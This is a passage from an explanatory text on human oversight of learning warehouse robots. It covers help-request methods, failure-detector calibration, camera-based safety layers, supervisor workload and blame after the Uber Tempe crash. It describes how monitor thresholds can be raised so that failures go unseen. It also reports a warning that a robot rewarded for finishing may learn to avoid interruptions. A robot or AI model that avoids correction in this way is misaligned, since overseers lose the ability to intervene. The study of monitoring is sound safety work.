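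The supervisor chooses an intervention budget, such as 1 per cent of time steps. The software scores each situation for novelty and risk, and sets a threshold for each so that 1 per cent of the scores from situations the robot has already met lie above it. The robot asks for help if either score exceeds its threshold. In a simulated peg task, novelty triggered requests in 1.15 per cent of steps and risk in 0.79 per cent, so the total was nearly double the budget.

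After training, the robot completed that task in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in all 20 attempts with help. Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to look after three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 under the next-best methods, and the players found more pairs of cards than with the other methods that let the robots ask for help. A real surgical robot threaded a cable around pegs in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help.

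Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used questions to deal with ambiguous instructions. If somebody tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl beside a plastic one, the robot should ask which bowl they mean. In their method, KnowNo, a language model lists four possible actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model gives each option y a confidence, f(y). The researchers calibrate the method on 400 example situations with known answers, which gives a cut-off, q̂. The robot keeps every option for which

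f(y) ≥ 1 − q̂

If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose. The cut-off depends on how often the user is willing to let the robot be wrong, so a user who wants fewer mistakes will get more questions.

The researchers tried KnowNo on a real mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent. The robot asked for help in 67 per cent of trials and chose a correct plan in 87 per cent. It completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, because it couldn't carry out some of the actions it had chosen correctly. Without any help it completed 51 per cent. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people answer correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. The method doesn't check whether the arm's path is clear. In the warehouse, the robot could ask which of two small boxes a picker wants, but the scanner would still have to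 protect the picker while the arm fetched the box.

The two methods respond differently when a model gets worse. KnowNo has a target success rate, so a robot with a less reliable model asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in a test without the robot, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87 per cent but requests for help rose from 67 to 86 per cent. ThriftyDAgger has a target number of requests. If an update doubles every risk score and the engineers recalculate the thresholds, the risk threshold doubles too. The robot then asks for help no more often than before, even though it is more likely to fail.

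Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be lower at night, when fewer operators are available. That makes sense for a robot practising alone in a laboratory, but whoever runs a warehouse with night cleaners should instead give the robots easier work at night or keep them out of occupied aisles.

### Recalibrating monitors after an update

A detector calibrated for last week's policy may not work with this week's, just as a new monitor may not work with an old policy after a rollback. *SAFE* tested two versions of one model that other researchers had trained separately for different robots. The versions had different internal features, so each needed its own detector. A weekly update will probably change the features less, but the warehouse can't know whether the detector still works without another test.

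The update may also cause different failures. If the robot stops dropping glossy boxes and starts crushing them, a detector trained on dropped boxes may miss the crushing.

Collecting new failures takes longer as the policy improves. If it succeeds in 97 per cent of attempts, the engineers need about 1,000 attempts to see 30 failures, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes per attempt. Successful attempts are much easier to collect, so a team in a hurry could use them to reset the false-alarm threshold in an afternoon without checking whether the detector still catches failures.

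A monitor can also become unreliable because its surroundings change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to improve *SAFE* for scenes with clutter, different lighting and new objects. They added distracting objects to ordinary scenes, reworded the instructions and ran the policy again. They used these runs both to train the detector and to set its threshold.

On a real Franka arm, this raised the detector's score for separating failures from successes from 0.55 to 0.67 with π0-FAST, and from 0.26 to 0.38 with a related model, π0. Rajaprakash and colleagues calculate this score differently from the *SAFE* team, so the two teams' results aren't comparable. They also found that a detector trained in simulation and calibrated on a real robot could do better than one trained only on real attempts, which are more expensive to collect.

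These are real improvements, but the F1 scores are less encouraging. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that the detector catches. With π0 on the real arm, *SAFECAST* averaged 0.54, while flagging every attempt as a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the attempts failed. With π0-FAST, *SAFECAST* scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for flagging every attempt. A warehouse should test a new detector against simple alternatives like this before relying on the detector.

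### When fewer alarms hide more failures

False alarms stop work, and people who get too many may start ignoring alarms. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes the monitor miss real failures and can make a worse policy look as safe as the one it replaced.

Suppose the old policy failed 100 times a week and the detector caught 80 of those failures. The new policy fails 200 times a week, and at the old threshold the detector would catch 160. The supervisors complain about the extra work, so a manager raises the threshold until the detector again catches 80 failures a week. The weekly report shows no change in interventions, but missed failures have risen from 20 to 120.

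To notice this, the warehouse needs measurements that don't depend on the alarm. It can count dropped boxes, contacts with people and how often the scanner has to stop each robot. People can also review a random sample of attempts in which no alarm sounded. If they find no failures in 300 such attempts, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate among attempts without an alarm below about 1 per cent. That limit is too loose for serious injuries, but the review would reveal the manager's change if the robots make only a few thousand grasps a week.

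The threshold should have the same protection as the speed limit in the settings file. Anyone who wants to raise it should have to show the safety engineer how many known failures the detector would miss at the new setting. If the supervisors can't handle the extra alarms, the warehouse can run fewer robots or go back to the old policy.

### Learned perception in the safety layer

The scanner in the warehouse reacts the same way to a picker, a cart or a loose sheet of plastic. This makes it easy to test but causes many unnecessary stops. The scanner also covers only a thin slice of the aisle and can't detect anything around corners.

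Newer systems use learned perception to get around these limits. Halos for Robotics (NVIDIA, 2026) combines computing hardware, sensors and safety software. NVIDIA says its "Outside-In" design adds cameras around the worksite and AI agents that can change how a robot behaves. If a camera above aisle 5 detected a picker behind a cart, the system could slow the robot before the robot's own scanner had a clear view. Agility is among the first companies to build parts of Halos into its humanoids.

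NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* claims that Halos helps robots work more safely and efficiently around people, and cites the company's experience with safety systems for self-driving cars. A good argument for the approach is that a system that can tell a picker from a cart, and predict where the picker is going, can slow the robot earlier for the picker and less often for the cart. Business Report, summarising a Bloomberg article, adds that NVIDIA wants redundancy, so that another system can step in if one misreads the scene.

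Michael Bearman takes the opposite view in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026). The objection from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, is that nobody can yet show that a learned detector misses people rarely enough. Standards commonly require a robot's safety functions to reach "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can estimate the dangerous failure rate of a relay or a scanner from the failure rates of its parts, but those rates don't show how often a neural network misses people when all its hardware is working.

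Suppose people cross a robot's path ten times an hour and the network misses one crossing in 10,000. It will miss someone every 1,000 hours on average. To reduce that to one miss in a million hours, it could miss only one crossing in 10 million, and the 3/n rule would require 30 million crossings without a miss to support that claim. Not every miss would cause a collision, but the network would still fall far short of the standard's figure.

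Redundant sensors can greatly reduce misses. If a scanner and a camera each miss a person in one of every 1,000 crossings, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person only once in a million crossings. But the misses may be related. If a picker crouches behind a stack of boxes, out of both sensors' view, once in 20,000 crossings, the combined system will miss people at least that often.

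Certification doesn't settle the question yet. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reports that the testing company TÜV Rheinland was inspecting the main parts of Halos for "certification readiness". Another testing company, TÜV SÜD, had already certified the underlying operating software, Halos Core, to the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. That is useful evidence about the software a safety application runs on, but it doesn't show how often a particular camera and network will miss a crouching picker in aisle 5. NVIDIA has an accredited laboratory that helps other companies prepare for outside certification, but each company still has to show that its own robot is safe. In the EU, a notified body may also need to assess a learned detector that triggers the stop.

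The disagreement matters most when the learned system can relax a restriction. Many functional-safety engineers could accept cameras that only trigger stops in addition to the scanner's. But much of the promised efficiency comes from letting the robot drive faster, or ignore an object in the scanner's zone, when the cameras detect nobody there. If the cameras miss someone, the robot could hit that person at the higher speed.

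The warehouse can start by letting the cameras slow the robots while the scanner keeps its full stopping distance. It can record every person the scanner detects but the cameras miss, and place dummies where the scanner can't see them. If the warehouse later lets the cameras raise the speed in an empty aisle, the robots should return to the lower speed whenever the video is late or the connection drops.

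## How human work changes as robots act on their own

Suppose the warehouse had started with arms that couldn't grasp anything by themselves. A remote operator would have controlled every movement of each arm and its gripper. Under shared control, the operator would have steered the gripper towards a box while software lined up the fingers and kept the elbow out of the aisle. Once a policy could finish most grasps, the operator would have watched one robot and taken over when it went wrong. Later, the operator would have responded to requests for help from a dozen robots. Eventually people might spend most of their time reviewing updates and incidents, and rarely control an arm directly.

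Each change leaves people with less practice at the work that remains. Someone who has operated a robot arm all day may recognise the small twist of a box that is about to slip. A new employee who starts by responding to the fleet's requests for help has never learned to recognise it, but has to handle the grasps that the policy couldn't manage.

### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater machines that included a ten-level scale of automation. Later researchers usually give the levels roughly as follows:

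| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
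| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The grasping policy operates at about level 8, because a supervisor can look up any grasp but isn't told about most of them. Friday's update is at level 5, because it loads only if the safety engineer approves it. Averaging the two levels to 6.5 would not accurately describe either the policy or the update.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different level. For example, a robot that asks a picker which of two boxes to fetch gathers and analyses the information by itself, leaves the choice to the picker, and then moves by itself. The paper recommends judging each level first by its effects on the person's workload,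 awareness and skills, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

The four numbers don't show how much time a person has to respond. Veto windows of 0.2 seconds and two days both count as level 6, but 0.2 seconds is too short for anyone to use. The robot's updates also need a separate set of numbers, because a robot that can grasp without approval may still need approval to change how it grasps. Luo and colleagues think a meaningful claim about autonomy should specify which decisions software now makes reliably and where human supervision has moved.

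### Fewer takeovers and more hours of oversight

Fewer takeovers do not necessarily mean less human work, though a company may present them that way. Luo and colleagues separate three kinds of effort, and one can fall while another rises. Control effort is the work of running the robot, including takeovers. Learning effort covers demonstrations, corrections and labels. Assurance effort covers audits, calibration, maintenance of the automatic checks, and approvals.

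The warehouse's weekly hours for its fifty robots might change like this:

| Work | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control: takeovers of three minutes each | 60 hours (1,200 takeovers) | 15 hours (300 takeovers) |
| Learning: demonstrations, corrections and labels | 20 hours | 30 hours |
| Assurance: audits, calibration, approvals and incident reviews | 15 hours | 60 hours |
| Total | 95 hours | 105 hours |

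In this example, takeovers have fallen by 75 per cent, but total oversight has risen by about 11 per cent. Assurance takes longer because pickers now share the aisles with the robots, so each update needs more tests. The remaining failures are also rarer and harder to explain.

The extra hours may still be worthwhile. Control effort grows with the number of robots, but much of the work of checking an update is the same for fifty robots as for two hundred. If the fleet grew to two hundred and the other work stayed the same, the total would be 150 hours a week, or 45 minutes per robot, compared with almost two hours per robot in the first month. The company could truthfully report that oversight had either risen or fallen, so it should publish all three kinds of effort and the size of the fleet.

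Olsen and Goodrich made a similar point about hand-programmed robots in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. A robot may run alone for a long time, but designers who have to keep reprogramming it are still interacting with it, and that can take far more effort than steering it.

### How HIL-SERL reduces takeovers

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents some of the best evidence that human takeovers can become less frequent during training. In the paper's method, HIL-SERL, a person watches a real robot practise and corrects it with a hand-held controller, and reinforcement learning uses both the corrections and the robot's own attempts. The researchers compared this method with policies that learned by imitation, in most cases from a similar number of corrections.

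| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB connector | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

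The researchers define the intervention rate as the share of time steps in an attempt when a person controls the robot, and average it over 20 attempts. In the tasks they plotted, the rate fell to 0 per cent during training. People took over for long periods early on, but brief corrections were enough later. With the imitation method, the rate did not fall consistently.

Without the corrections, even with 200 demonstrations, the robot succeeded only 48 per cent of the time on the memory card task and never on the dashboard task. It still learned to flip an object in a pan every time.

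The intervention rate was zero, but people still recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations for each task, labelled about 1,200 examples to train a success detector, and reset some scenes by hand. The tests used 100 trials per task, so by the 3/n rule the true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent. The researchers also didn't vary the conditions extensively or test the policies in unstructured surroundings, such as an aisle with people in it.

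Other tasks can need much more help. *UniIntervene* (2026) used HIL-SERL on five tasks and reported intervention rates from 28.7 to 49.8 per cent, with an average of 34.3 per cent. The policies succeeded 81 per cent of the time. Adding the paper's automated intervention system cut the average intervention rate to 14.6 per cent and raised success to 88 per cent. A robot maker that quotes an intervention rate should therefore state the task and the stage of training.

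### Why a rescue isn't the policy's success

If a person rescues half of a robot's attempts, the success rate during training can be high even though the policy is still poor. *ReF-HIL* (2026) avoids this by counting a success as autonomous only when nobody intervened, and by testing the finished policies separately without human help.

The training software has to make the same distinction. Many reinforcement-learning methods use a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. If a person rescues a slipping box, an ordinary critic may give a high value to the loosened grip that caused the slip. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) finds this error in existing methods that treat every step alike when an attempt succeeds after a person intervenes.

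*TORL-VLA* (2026) adds a second critic that stops the credit at the takeover. The robot chooses ten small movements at a time, which take half a second. Leaving out the end of an attempt, the second critic learns to predict

y = R − c·m + (1 − m)·γ¹⁰·Q′

where R is the reward during that half-second, Q′ is the estimated value of what comes next, and γ is 0.99, which makes later rewards count slightly less. If a person takes over immediately after the policy's movements, m is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The cost of an intervention, c, is 1.

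Suppose the situation after the slip is worth 0.9 because people nearly always save the box. An ordinary critic would value the policy's movement at 0.99¹⁰ × 0.9, or about 0.81, while the second critic values it at −1. Training still uses the person's own movements as examples to imitate.

The researchers tested this on a real robot arm that placed a cup, closed a latch and moved an egg. The full system completed all three in 28 of 30 attempts without help, compared with 23 for a similar method that lacked both the second critic and touch data during its online training. Removing only the second critic reduced successes by two or three out of 30 on each task, but luck could explain much of that difference. The evidence from training is clearer. In the last 50 practice attempts at locking the latch, people controlled 18 per cent of the steps with the second critic and 25 per cent without it.

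The method assumes that people take over when the robot is about to fail. If a warehouse attendant takes over because a picker has come close to the robot, the software may wrongly learn that the grasp was bad, so the attendant should record the reason. Penalizing the robot for interventions could also encourage movements that look safe to the attendant but aren't. Luo and colleagues warn that a robot rewarded for finishing may learn to avoid interruptions. They say safe training should give it no reason to seek or avoid them.

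### How many robots one person can help

Suppose a robot works alone for an average of T_u minutes before it needs help, and the help takes T_h minutes. The number of robots one person can look after is then at most

N = (T_u + T_h) / T_h

Olsen and Goodrich call this the fan-out. With 30 minutes unattended and two minutes of help, it is 32/2, or 16 robots.

This works only if the robots need help one at a time. Helping sixteen of them would fill every minute of the supervisor's time, so if two needed help at once, every robot after them would also have to wait. A standard queueing model gives a more realistic estimate. It assumes that robots fail independently, that both times vary randomly around their averages, and that a robot stands still while it waits.

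| Robots | Time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48% | 1.3 minutes |
| 12 | 69% | 2.8 minutes |
| 16 | 86% | 5.4 minutes |

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that measure, twelve robots would already be close to the limit.

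Cummings and Mitchell also corrected the fan-out formula for waiting time, W:

N = T_u / (T_h + W) + 1

The waiting time, W, includes time in the queue and the time before the supervisor notices that a machine needs help. If W averages three minutes, the estimate for the warehouse falls from 16 robots to 7. In the experiment, each person supervised four simulated military drones. Allowing for waiting time reduced the estimated number of drones a person could supervise by up to 67 per cent, mostly because people had lost track of what was happening. The estimate fell by 36 per cent even with a highly automated system that needed people only for exceptions.

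A bad update can cause much longer waits, because the robots all run the same policy and are likely to fail together. If an unfamiliar wrapping stops sixteen robots at once and the supervisor spends two minutes on each, the last one waits 30 minutes for help. The supervisor may need more than two minutes for each robot because, as Olsen and Goodrich point out, interactions take more effort when a person has to remember the state of many machines.

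Measurements of fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once, vary. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight. *FleetScape* (2026) used a similar formula to choose the size of a drone fleet. Its pilots needed about 5 seconds to send a charged drone back up and 51 seconds to plan a new route. Its figures imply a fan-out of roughly nine to twelve drones.

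*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from trials with one robot that ten robots in training would keep an operator busy 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It also warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts may come at once or how long a robot may wait for help. The warehouse should choose the number of robots based on the longest wait it can accept, and make sure each robot can wait safely near people. If a robot pins a picker, someone in the aisle must be able to free the picker without waiting for the remote supervisor.

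### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave those same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The person also gets little practice, although handling a failure may take more skill than normal work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training.

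Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People made navigation decisions with one of five levels of computer assistance, from none to full automation, and then had to decide alone when the computer failed. People who had used full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. They had noticed much the same information but understood it less well, while people with intermediate levels of assistance kept more of their understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from making decisions to watching the computer make them. A supervisor watching the screen may therefore see the elbow move into the aisle without realising what it means.

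In the most serious example, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but it was designed to delay braking for another second. Uber had also switched off the car's original automatic braking system during automated driving.

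The safety driver had spent about a third of the drive looking at her phone, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it rarely reviewed the video it recorded inside its cars.

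After the crash, Uber returned to two-person crews and began monitoring drivers' attention live. These precautions are sensible, but the NTSB's investigation didn't measure how well they worked. A second crew member can become bored too, or assume that the first is paying attention.

*Introducing ROADS* (2025) studied remote operators who handle requests from automated vehicles instead of watching them constantly. In simulation, 23 people used three interfaces to help vehicles past road works, with up to four requests at a time. Requests went unattended for longer as their number rose. The delay was shortest with an interface for planning the vehicle's path and longest with one for guiding its trajectory. Better interfaces can therefore reduce waiting, but operators still have to divide their attention between requests.

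The warehouse could give supervisors short shifts and have them drive an arm regularly. It could also ask them to choose between grasps in difficult cases, since Endsley and Kiris found that people understood more when they kept making some decisions. None of these measures would make a supervisor fast enough to prevent a sudden blow, so the pickers would still need the independent safety layer.

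### Can people judge updates well?

People who approve updates have more time than people who watch robots, but they can still have too little. Suppose the safety engineer needs ten hours to review an update properly and has 30 hours a week for this work, enough for three updates. If the company adds sites and sends the engineer nine updates a week, each gets three hours and 20 minutes, and the engineer will probably drop the slowest checks, such as the tests with a padded dummy.

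The engineer also needs evidence about people's safety, not only a grasp success rate. Giving the engineer practice at recognizing dangerous updates is harder. If one in 50 weekly updates is dangerous, the engineer sees about one a year and may never learn what one looks like.

Research on visual search suggests that making something rare causes people to miss it more often. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. An engineer reviews an update much more slowly and deliberately, so these figures don't predict how many dangerous updates the engineer would miss. But if dangerous updates are rare, the engineer could also come to expect that every update is safe.

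In a later laboratory study, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when targets became rare again.

The warehouse could do something similar by occasionally giving the engineer a release ticket with a known fault, such as a missing stopping test or a longer elbow reach. The robots must be unable to load these test updates even if the engineer signs them. The engineer should know that such tests happen and be shown the fault afterwards. If the engineer misses three out of ten, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. That range is too wide for ranking engineers, but three misses would be a good reason to improve the review.

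The engineer must also be able to refuse an update without losing pay or promotion. A long run of approvals doesn't show that the engineer has this freedom, because the updates may all have been good. The warehouse can check what happened after each refusal, including whether managers took the decision away from the engineer or kept asking for another review until they got a signature. If there are more updates than the engineer can review, the extra ones should wait and never load automatically because a deadline has passed.

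Approval requests should be rare enough for people to take them seriously. If an engineer has to approve every change to a log file, they may approve a change to the robot's speed limit just as quickly. Software can approve changes that cannot affect movement or safeguards, as long as someone checks a sample of them.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the person nearest the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

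The Tempe crash fits this description in part. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She had some control, since she could have watched the road and braked. But she hadn't chosen the delay before braking or the one-person crew, and her inattention was a predictable result of the job Uber gave her.

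The case for naming a responsible person is still strong. Pickers need to know who can withdraw a policy, and investigators need to know who can explain why it was running. When ten people share a decision, each may assume that another has checked the robot's elbow. A named engineer also has a personal reason to refuse a doubtful update, and can cite that responsibility when a manager wants to hurry.

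Matching a person's responsibility to what they can control can address both concerns. The remote supervisor can answer for ignoring an alarm that arrived in time, but not for the robot hitting someone before anyone could react. The safety engineer can answer for signing without reading the test results. If the company allowed three hours for a ten-hour review, the manager who set that limit should answer for it and should also have to sign the release ticket.
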